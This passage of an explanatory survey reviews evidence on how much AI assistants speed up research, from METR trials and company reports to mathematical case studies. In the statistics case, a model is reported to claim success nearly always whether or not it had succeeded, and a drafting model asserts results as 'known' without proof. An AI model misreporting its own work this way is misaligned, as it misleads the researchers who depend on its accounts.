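All four scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The AI's ideas also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's lead disappeared, but weak evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

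The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and many score it as if it will. Suppose a project would deserve an 8 if its method works and a 3 if it doesn't, and the chance of success is 30%. Its expected score once the work is done is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5, but a reviewer who assumes success gives the proposal an 8. One reviewer in the first study wrote that an AI proposal would be worth accepting at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed.

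Carrying out the projects also revealed faults that few reviewers had considered beforehand, such as weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Some AI proposals were too ambitious to carry out in three months. One included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which impressed the reviewers. The researcher assigned to the project used a language model as the rater instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized this change. In total, researchers replaced the human raters in six AI proposals and in none of the experts' proposals. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left out those six, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of it.

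Selection may also have contributed. Anyone who generates thousands of ideas and keeps the ones that look best on paper will tend to keep ideas that look better than they are. A philosopher who asks an assistant for fifty arguments and develops the most striking one would have the same problem.

Prompting research differs greatly from philosophy because researchers can test whether a prompt makes a model more accurate. But people often judge new philosophical arguments as those reviewers judged proposals, from a short statement. Suppose an assistant defends approval voting by calling a ballot honest whenever the voter ticks everyone they prefer to any candidate they have ticked. This seems to answer the earlier objection about the voter who likes A slightly more than B and detests C, since ticking only A now counts as honest. Working through the definition shows that ticking both A and B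 is honest too, so the voter still has to choose between two honest ballots on strategic grounds. In philosophy, working through an argument like this takes the place of the 103 hours of experiments, and if the philosopher skips it, no failed experiment will reveal the flaw.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Most people who use an assistant want to know whether they do better with it than without it. For some tasks they should also ask whether the AI would do better without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

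*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

A *g* of 0.5 means that two averages are half a standard deviation apart, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The second result depended on the task. When the task was to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 of the 370 comparisons and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. So there is fairly good evidence that combinations do better at creating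 than at deciding, but not that they beat both people and AI at creating.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered even more. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. The same experimenters also had people and an AI identify birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

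Conceptual work includes both creation tasks, such as finding an objection, and decision tasks, such as accepting or rejecting it. On Cooper and colleagues' dataset, experts agreed with each other more than with GPT-5, so an expert working with GPT-5 might have been like the people who identified birds. A student, or an expert with a much stronger model, might be more like the people who read the hotel reviews. It is hard to know which comparison applies to an open philosophical question, because nobody can count the correct answers.

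Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and finds the same pattern in 420 papers, almost all of them different from the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because the others had not tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 when outliers are excluded. The AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks and did about as well as they did in creation tasks.

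People and AI working together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. These experiments also differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, but it is reasonable to try. A philosopher could have the assistant search for counterexamples and judge for themselves which ones succeed.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the new analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they consider a sanity check rather than proof of accuracy. Small experiments reported larger gains over people working without AI than large ones did, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

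### Documents written with AI

Scientific abstracts are closer to what philosophers write than hotel reviews are. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which researchers edited abstracts for a hypothetical conference and other researchers reviewed them. The AI-written abstracts could become about as acceptable as the human-written ones with very little editing. When participants didn't know the source, they made more changes to the human-written abstracts, often because the AI's seemed more readable. However, an abstract summarises finished research, so the trial tested the quality of the presentation, not of the argument being summarised.

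A larger experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. compared two ways of using AI. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, divided 388 employees into pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, so the experiment can't show whether AI helps. Half of the pairs used it however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

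The plans written under the protocol averaged 10.7 out of 22, and the other plans averaged 15.6. Of the 97 pairs assigned to the protocol, 26 produced no document, compared with 4 of the other 97 pairs.

There are several problems with attributing this to the protocol:

- All the pairs without the protocol worked in the morning and all the pairs with it in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness alone would have to be about three times as harmful as earlier research suggests. But the sessions may have differed in other ways, for example in how well the network coped.
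- A language model graded the plans and tended to prefer long ones. The pairs without the protocol wrote 740 words on average and the others 454. Allowing for length reduces the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3.
- The pairs that failed to produce a document may have been unlike the rest. On the assumption most favourable to the protocol, the difference is again about 3.3 points. That calculation doesn't allow for length, so the two corrections together would presumably leave a smaller difference.
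- Many pairs couldn't follow the protocol. Of the 165 people in this group who said what they had done, 77 had been unable to meet their partner and only 37 had used Copilot together as instructed.

The result is a good reason not to impose an untested procedure on people who are short of time. It is weaker evidence against talking first and letting an AI draft afterwards, since few pairs managed to work that way.

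After this, each person wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, covering privacy, jobs and energy use. Before writing, those who had followed the protocol were trained to treat AI as a "thought partner" and practised going back and forth with it. The others learned Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance. But 68% of all the documents got full marks, which left little room for improvement, so Farach and colleagues also compared the share of perfect scores. It was 77% with the thought-partner training and 62% without.

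The researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data, and 55% of the people with the thought-partner training and 37% of the others never submitted a document. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 67 of 194 people with the training and 76 of 194 without it wrote a document that got full marks. Some of the people who didn't submit had left at the end of a long day, so this count isn't a fair measure of the training either. The experiment doesn't show whether treating an assistant as a thought partner helps.

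Both tasks are very different from answering conceptual questions. The grading rubric for the plans gave points for naming opportunities and risks in specific terms, and a pair could earn most of those points without resolving any difficult question.

### Output that outruns evaluation

Researchers who work with AI may also run out of time to read what it produces. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with the help of several assistants. The topic was how to trace the development of a research idea and find its gaps when people work with agents. An observer in each team recorded what happened to the AI's output. In 33 recorded interactions, the teams accepted the output once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

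Sankaran and Banerjee infer a "consumption bottleneck", in which AI produces material faster than a team can evaluate it. If assistants produce 20 pages an hour and the team can check 8, the backlog grows by 12 pages an hour, and a faster assistant makes it grow faster. One participating team similarly wrote that it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions about them, and another decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Two teams admitted to having "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

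This is a plausible account, but the pilot can't establish it. There was no group without AI, and people who have to write a paper in 100 minutes will skip checks whatever tools they have. The 27 missing decisions don't show that the teams used 27 outputs unchecked, because team members may have decided privately or the observers may have failed to keep up. The full title includes the claim "The AI worked. The research didn't.", but nobody graded the papers, so there is no way to know whether the research was worse than it would have been without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge these limits and present the bottleneck as a hypothesis. A proper test would compare teams with and without AI under the same range of deadlines and have independent experts grade the papers.

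The topic was partly conceptual, since people can disagree about what counts as a gap in an idea. The problem could well be worse for entirely conceptual questions, where a team can't run code to check the output. But philosophers rarely have only 100 minutes, and they can put off reading an argument until they have time.

### Trials closer to philosophy

Two studies used clearly conceptual questions. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from what appears to be the three-year study of philosophy scholars that Weinberg describes. Each year the participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, proposed philosophical questions that they thought would distinguish human from AI answers. Eleven philosophers with doctorates answered one question each, and a current OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants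 then rated the unlabelled answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as rigour, depth and originality.

| Year | Model | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The AI improved greatly, but the human scores also rose, even though the same eleven people answered every year. The questions or the raters' standards may have changed. Participants received only 40 yuan a year, so the philosophers had little reason to spend long on their answers. Meng and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as unfinished. The study also compared AI alone with people alone, so it can't show what any of the eleven would have written with the model's help.

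*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials in which people and AI worked on the same question. Small groups discussed for ten minutes whether AI should be used in healthcare. In some groups, a bot joined in after two, five and eight minutes with arguments that nobody had mentioned yet. This broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew that the bot was an AI.

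Whether to use AI in healthcare depends partly on evidence and partly on values, so the question is much closer to philosophy than a company's action plan is. However, the range of arguments doesn't measure quality, because a group could hear a decisive new argument and ignore it.

Neither study randomly assigned philosophers to work with or without an assistant, but existing methods would make such a trial possible. Philosophers could write critiques of the same positions, some with an assistant and some without, and experts who didn't know how each critique was produced could rate its centrality and strength, as Cooper and colleagues' raters did. A third set written by the AI alone would show whether the philosophers had improved on it. Given what happened to the research ideas, the experts should rate the critiques again after the defenders of each position have had time to reply.

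## How much time AI saves in different kinds of intellectual work

An assistant can cut a day of searching for papers to an hour, but finishing the article may still take months. The time AI saves on a whole project depends on how much of the work it speeds up and how long it takes to check the output.

### The speedup of a whole project

Suppose a project takes *T* hours without AI, and part *i* of it takes *tᵢ* of those hours. With AI, that part goes *sᵢ* times as fast, but checking the AI's work adds *c* hours to the project. Then

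speedup = *T* / (sum of all *tᵢ*/*sᵢ* + *c*)

The hours include only a person's working time, so the time an agent runs overnight doesn't count. The table applies the formula to an invented philosophy project. Its numbers illustrate the formula and don't come from any study.

| Part of the project | Hours without AI | Speedup | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Formulating the question | 15 | 1 | 15 |
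| Arguments | 35 | 1.25 | 28 |
| Formal work | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Writing | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Checking the AI's output | – | – | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 1.47 | 68 |

The speedup of 1.47 is much closer to the figure for arguments than to the figures for literature and formal work. The speedup also depends heavily on how long checking takes. With no checking it would be 1.67, and with 40 hours of checking AI would save no time.

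If literature, formal work and writing took no time, the philosopher would still spend 51 hours on the question, the arguments and the checking, and the overall speedup would be only 1.96. That is 17 hours less than the total in the table. Doubling the speedup for arguments from 1.25 to 2.5 would save 14 hours without any other improvement. Checking would probably take more than 8 hours, though, since a faster assistant tends to produce more material to check.

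### Speed and value

In practice, people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, but the formula assumes that they do the same work as they would have done without it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, therefore distinguishes the speedup from the value gain, which is how much more worthwhile work a person produces.

In one of METR's examples, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and making changes to a program. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a program change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. METR assumes that the value of the day's work is √(documents × program changes), in which case the engineer does best to spend four hours on each kind of task. That makes 4 documents and 0.8 of a program change without AI, and 4 of each with it. There are three ways to say how much AI has helped:

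- The old day's work would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.67.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of 8, a speedup of 3.
- The value of the day's work has risen from √3.2 to √16, a gain of 2.24.

METR argues that the value gain lies between the two speedups if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about utility functions, which describe how value depends on the mix of tasks. METR's economists accepted that they had simplified but maintained that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. METR itself raises a more practical worry, that people may misjudge how much AI helps them or may use it now because they expect to get better at it. In that case the order could even reverse.

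METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and which adds much less value than the time saved suggests. For example, a philosopher might have an assistant classify two hundred published replies to an objection. That could save a month of work by hand, but if the article needed only the three best replies, the philosopher would not have spent a month classifying them all without AI.

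Even economy-wide estimates can have this problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that people use the Claude chatbot for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks five times as fast. On standard assumptions, output then rises by about 0.11 × ln 5, or 17%. METR suspects that this is too high. People who write memos will bring Claude the ones it can write quickly, so a fivefold speedup on those is weak evidence of how much it would speed up the rest. The same applies to a philosopher who brings an assistant only the questions it handles well.

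### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed, or how much longer their tasks would take without AI. Three others were about value:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's,
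- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them,
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. When METR asked the same question about different dates, the median value gain was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 for March 2027.

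METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value because people take on extra tasks. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. If the academic spends a tenth of the week on it, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. But if the academic had already spent a tenth of the week on websites before AI, the same 30-fold saving gives a speedup of only 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/30), or 1.11. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the economics of how people respond to price changes to approach questions such as whether to use the share of time from before or after AI.

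Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger value gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group METR examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that these employees know its earlier research on how people overestimate AI's help, and correct for it. But they may overcorrect, or do work that AI helps with less. METR gives no figure for theoretical or philosophical work, and the respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, so the medians may not apply to philosophers.

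There are other reasons to doubt the survey results. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. The questions about months and fractions should have received roughly equivalent answers, but the answers clearly differed. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a value gain of at least 10 on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

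### What METR found when it timed developers

METR had already compared such impressions with measurements in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. 16 experienced open-source developers listed programming tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. They were using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many had little experience with AI tools, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup, especially in philosophy, where nobody is timing them.

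A second trial began in August 2025, using newer tools and including ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). In the formula, these are speedups of 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the new results are unreliable and probably understate how much AI helps. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others had agents working on one task while they did something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

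The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, whereas looking only at tasks that people give to AI overrepresents them. METR (2026) estimated time savings between 1.5-fold and 13-fold from records of AI-assisted work by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the benefit and warns that a tenfold time saving on those tasks probably doesn't mean ten times as much value. The true figure for a programmer in early 2026 could lie anywhere in a wide range.

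### More code and slightly more software

Another approach is to count what developers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year as the adopter would have been a worse comparison, because many may have been using AI privately.

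Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased lines of code about 17-fold. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. The same pattern appears with individual tools. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

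Since the developers chose when to adopt the tools, some may have started using them just as they were getting busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking for differences in activity before adoption and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias would not easily explain why the effect is so much smaller for releasing software than for writing code.

Their explanation is that AI makes code much faster to write, but people still have to review it and prepare a release. They also looked at four software marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

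In philosophy, a draft paragraph or an objection might correspond to a commit, and a published article to a release. If philosophy resembles software in this respect, someone who drafts three times as many objections might finish only a few more articles. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, where AI use is most advanced. The effect could be even smaller in philosophy, which has no automatic tests to help with reviewing. But some articles are much simpler to put together than a large program, and one good objection can be enough for an article.

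### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The most recent figures on research itself come from AI companies reporting on their own staff and products. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, partly because benchmark results may not reflect how much companies automate in practice.

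According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. This measures how much researchers use agents, not how much of the agents' work they needed. OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

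An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is a sensible way to avoid guessing for software, but it would exclude most conceptual work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, perhaps because agents are bad at planning or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had said that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided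 little evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Reviewing code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. The research-sprint teams had the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole.

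Anthropic also tested a kind of judgement that is closer to conceptual work. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude model compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done, and preferred Mythos Preview's in 64% of cases. In another 127 cases where the researcher's move had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that an assistant may be most useful for a second opinion when someone is already stuck, though the judge was also an AI and could see how the work had turned out.

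Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, according to the company's own index. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't measure how much time people save, since some tasks take a long time to supervise.

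### From more output to more research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In his simplest model, researchers spent a share *β* of their time on coding before AI, code output has risen by a factor *M*, and everything else is as slow as before. Then

increase in research output = *M*^*β*

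With *β* = 0.5 and *M* = 8, this is √8, or about 2.8. The speedup formula gives at most 2 when half the work gets no faster. Kwa's figure is higher because his researchers write much more code, rather than the same code in less time, and he assumes the extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work.

How far it can do so depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In the general version of the model, where AI makes coding *g* times as fast,

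increase in research output = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

When *σ* is 0, research requires code and other work in fixed proportions, and the expression becomes 1 / (*β*/*g* + 1 − *β*), the speedup formula for two parts and no checking. As *σ* approaches 1, the expression approaches *g*^*β*, which is Kwa's simplest model. Higher values of *σ* mean code can replace other work more easily.

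Kwa argues that *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between code and all other research, must be at least about 0.5 at Anthropic. If it were 0.3, code output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers now spent just 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software, but theirs is between AI output at one stage of production and human effort at the next. Even a low *σ* would change Kwa's estimate little, because he takes the eightfold increase in code as given. With *σ* = 0.3, research output would still have risen about 2.6-fold.

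The estimate depends more on whether a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written by a person. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI, though this central estimate is uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold and the increase in research output about 2-fold. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5-fold. These last two figures are for researchers' output, not AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

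The elasticity matters more for the invented philosophy project, which starts from the speedup of each part rather than from an observed rise in output. Without the checking time, the project's speedup is 1.67 if the article needs literature, arguments and writing in fixed proportions. In Kwa's simplest model, where more of one can partly make up for less of another, the value gain is 1.93, the product of the parts' speedups, each raised to the power of its share of the time. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for much of philosophy, because reading twice as many papers doesn't help an argument with a false premise, though it might turn up a better argument.

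### Work without a finished answer

All the measurements above come from programming or from research at AI companies, much of which is also programming. *T* would also be harder to estimate for philosophy, alignment theory or strategy research, because it only makes sense if the work with AI and the work without it end at the same point. A mathematician's proof is finished when it establishes the theorem, but someone working on whether approval voting is fair stops at a deadline or when more thinking no longer seems worthwhile.

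An AI assistant can change when a philosopher stops working on an article. The philosopher may stop early because the assistant's draft is fluent, which looks like a speedup even if the article is worse. If the assistant keeps raising new objections, the philosopher may work longer than they would have alone, and the extra time looks like a slowdown even if it improves the article.

The earlier attempt to defend approval voting by redefining an honest ballot is an example. A philosopher with an assistant might write up the new definition in an afternoon. Working alone, they might take a week, and notice along the way that the definition doesn't free voters from strategy. Comparing only the times would make AI look many times faster, but the results aren't equally good.

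One solution is to time a smaller task with an agreed endpoint, such as finding a critique that independent experts rate above 0.5 for centrality times strength. This is feasible, but it leaves out the time needed to decide what to believe after finding the critique. Another is to give everyone the same hours and compare the quality of their results. This measures a value gain instead of a speedup, and it depends on how well the experts can judge quality.

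It is also unclear which parts of philosophy would get faster. Iyer and a co-author, both research assistants, argue in *Does AI speed up research?* that AI helps least with research taste, the ability to pick good questions and promising ideas. They expect large savings in data analysis and experiments, which most philosophers don't do. This is an opinion based partly on their own work, and Anthropic suggests that AI may acquire taste later than other skills. If Iyer and the co-author are right for now, the 15 hours spent formulating the question in the invented project would be among the last to shrink.

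Time spent on later repairs should count as well. Suppose that using AI adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the invented project contains a mistake that takes 40 hours to fix. The expected time with AI then rises from 68 to 76 hours, and the speedup falls from 1.47 to 1.32. Somebody usually has to fix a serious fault in a program, so the repair time gets noticed. But a mistake in a philosophical argument may go unnoticed for years, and the philosopher would go on believing that AI had saved 32 hours.

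## Case reports from mathematics and theoretical science

Case reports are easiest to assess in mathematics, because people can check whether the assistant's contribution was correct. Several researchers have published their prompts, the errors that followed, and how they corrected them.

### Techniques from Google's Gemini projects

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies, mostly from theoretical computer science. Most of the researchers used an internal version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning model. The basic method is to break a problem into lemmas (intermediate results) or calculations that the researcher can check separately. Sometimes the researcher also gives the model an outline of the proof to fill in. When a step is wrong, the model often corrects it in the next answer if the researcher points out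 the exact mistake.

Some results needed hardly any of this. Two researchers gave Gemini a paper on dividing items among agents and asked it to find an open question there and solve it. In the paper, items arrive in random order, and a simple rule gives each one to the agent who gains most from it. A 2015 conjecture held that, on average, a second copy of an item added at the end of the order brings no more gain than the item itself would if moved there. Gemini built a case with three items and two agents and worked through all six possible orders. The gains from the copies came to 122.6 and those from the moved items to 121.8, so the conjecture is false. Anyone can check this with pencil and paper. In Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game, by contrast, somebody had to judge whether each case fell under the concept.

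For reviewing proofs, Woodruff and colleagues recommend adversarial self-correction, because a plain request to check a proof often gets a superficial answer. The prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. Review the paper, looking only for errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticise that review, verifying every derivation and asking whether each alleged error is real.
3. Write a revised review.
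4. Criticise it again and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

The researchers tried this on a cryptography preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who claimed to have found a long-sought way to produce very short proofs that a computation is correct. Their method compresses a long proof into a digest. Their definition required two valid proofs that agree on a certain part to give the same digest for every choice of random numbers, but their construction achieved this only for nearly every choice, and an attacker could look for the exceptions. The model found the mismatch and argued that the security proof depended on the stronger property. It also raised some less relevant points. Two outside cryptographers confirmed that the flaw was fatal. Guan and Yogev added a note to their preprint and helped write the case study.

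A philosopher could give an assistant the same five steps. But the experts could settle the cryptography case by comparing a definition with a construction, both of which were written out. It's also unclear how much the self-criticism contributed, since the case study doesn't report a controlled comparison with simpler prompts.

The models can also help apply ideas from one field to another. Euiwoong Lee, who works on algorithms for splitting networks, had reduced an open problem to a question in geometry. It concerns many arrows of equal length drawn from the centre of a sphere, no two of them pointing in nearly opposite directions. Lee needed to know whether cutting the sphere in half at random tends to leave more arrows on one side, by a margin proportional to their number. The model's proof that it does went roughly as follows. If the imbalance could be made as small as one likes, some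 limiting arrangement would have no imbalance. That arrangement would have to be symmetric, so it would contain opposite arrows, contradicting the condition on their directions.

Lee couldn't fully verify the answer at first because it had gaps and relied on measure theory, which his field rarely uses. He asked the model for a reference for each difficult step, looked up the theorems himself and gave them back to the model, which then wrote a proof he could follow. The proof shows that the imbalance has a positive minimum but not how large that minimum is, which Lee doesn't find completely satisfactory.

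Researchers can automate part of the checking when a formula has to match a number. In a physics case, the model proposed formulas for a difficult integral and wrote programs to compare them with a precise numerical value. Any error messages went straight back to the model. This eliminated more than 80% of about 600 approaches early on, without a person reading them. An argument about fairness can't be checked this way because there is no number to compare it with.

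### A paper from first prompt to last

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow tried to produce a whole paper with Gemini 3 Pro on a theorem he had never written up. The theorem concerns a table of zeros and ones, far too large to write out, that is guaranteed to have either a row of ones or a column of zeros. It can't have both, because the row and column would cross. Jin-Yi Cai had shown how to use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given row contains a zero, to decide which of the two the table has. Fortnow's theorem implies that finding the row or column is probably harder.

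By his count he needed eight prompts, apart from requests to compile the document. The work went like this:

1. Fortnow asked for a plan. Gemini's plan had the right ideas for the proof but left out Cai's result and the contrast between deciding and finding.
2. He told it to cite Cai and to add a corollary, a further result that follows from the theorem, about what would happen if finding were no harder than deciding.
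3. He told it to go ahead with the draft. Gemini proved the main theorem on its own, although he had expected to have to guide it through the proof.
4. The proof of the corollary was wrong, because it assumed that one class of problems is contained in another, which nobody has established. Fortnow pointed this out and named a weaker connection that would be enough. Gemini rewrote the proof accordingly.
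5. In places the draft said "it is known" instead of giving an argument. He asked for the details there and in the central construction.
6. He changed the title and emphasis, and had Gemini update the citations.

Fortnow spotted the error because he knew which relations between the classes are open. Someone without that knowledge would have seen only a fluent proof. The repair took one prompt because he could say exactly what was unproved and what to use instead. In a philosophical paper almost every interesting premise is open, so pointing out that a premise is open wouldn't tell the assistant what to change. Fortnow also decided which theorem to write up and what the paper should emphasise.

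### A statistics problem with GPT-5 Pro

Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, describes a problem on which he had been stuck for more than two years. The problem involves estimating a density, a curve that shows how common different values are, from data that have been shifted by an average of at most *ε*. He wanted to know how large an error is unavoidable in the worst case, even with the best method.

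Dobriban and a co-author had proved that the error must be at least a certain size and that a known method keeps it below another. The two bounds didn't match, and they couldn't tell which one to improve. The bounds depend on the number of data points and on *s*, a measure of how smooth the curve is. With one-dimensional data, *s* = 1 and so many data points that only the shift matters, the squared error behaves as follows, ignoring constant factors:

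| | Formula | At *ε* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, without AI | *ε*^(4/3) | 0.002 |
| Upper bound, without AI | *ε*^(2/3) | 0.046 |
| Final answer, with GPT-5 Pro | *ε*^(4/5) | 0.025 |

Both of the old bounds needed improvement. The old upper bound came from multiplying the size of the shift by the steepest slope of a function used in the estimate. GPT-5 Pro suggested instead following each data point from its original position to its shifted one and adding up the slopes along the way. For the lower bound, it suggested a technique from optimal transport theory, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Dobriban knew the basics of that theory but not this technique.

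Dobriban pasted the relevant part of the manuscript into GPT-5 Pro, asked for a better bound and checked the answer himself. This took hundreds of queries. The model cited a textbook for a result that the book proves only for ordinary Euclidean distance, so he had to find the paper that covered his case. For another step, neither he nor the model could find a suitable reference, so he sketched a proof and the model completed it. The model nearly always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. When he pointed out a mistake, it typically offered a longer and more complicated repair, and sometimes he had to give up.

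He estimates that the work took a few weeks instead of several months. METR found such guesses about one's own speed to be unreliable, but the earlier two years without a solution make this one more credible. He acknowledges that specialists in optimal transport may consider the techniques standard. Matching upper and lower bounds settled the question, provided that the proofs were right, whereas a debate about utilitarianism has no such endpoint.

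### One model drafting and another checking

A second model can do some of the checking. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (Chang, 2026) describes several months of work done this way. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Chang, a computer scientist, chose the direction of the work. Claude 4.6 did most of the calculation and drafting, and GPT 5.4 Thinking mainly checked particular points. The manuscript contains 630 formal results but doesn't claim to prove the conjecture.

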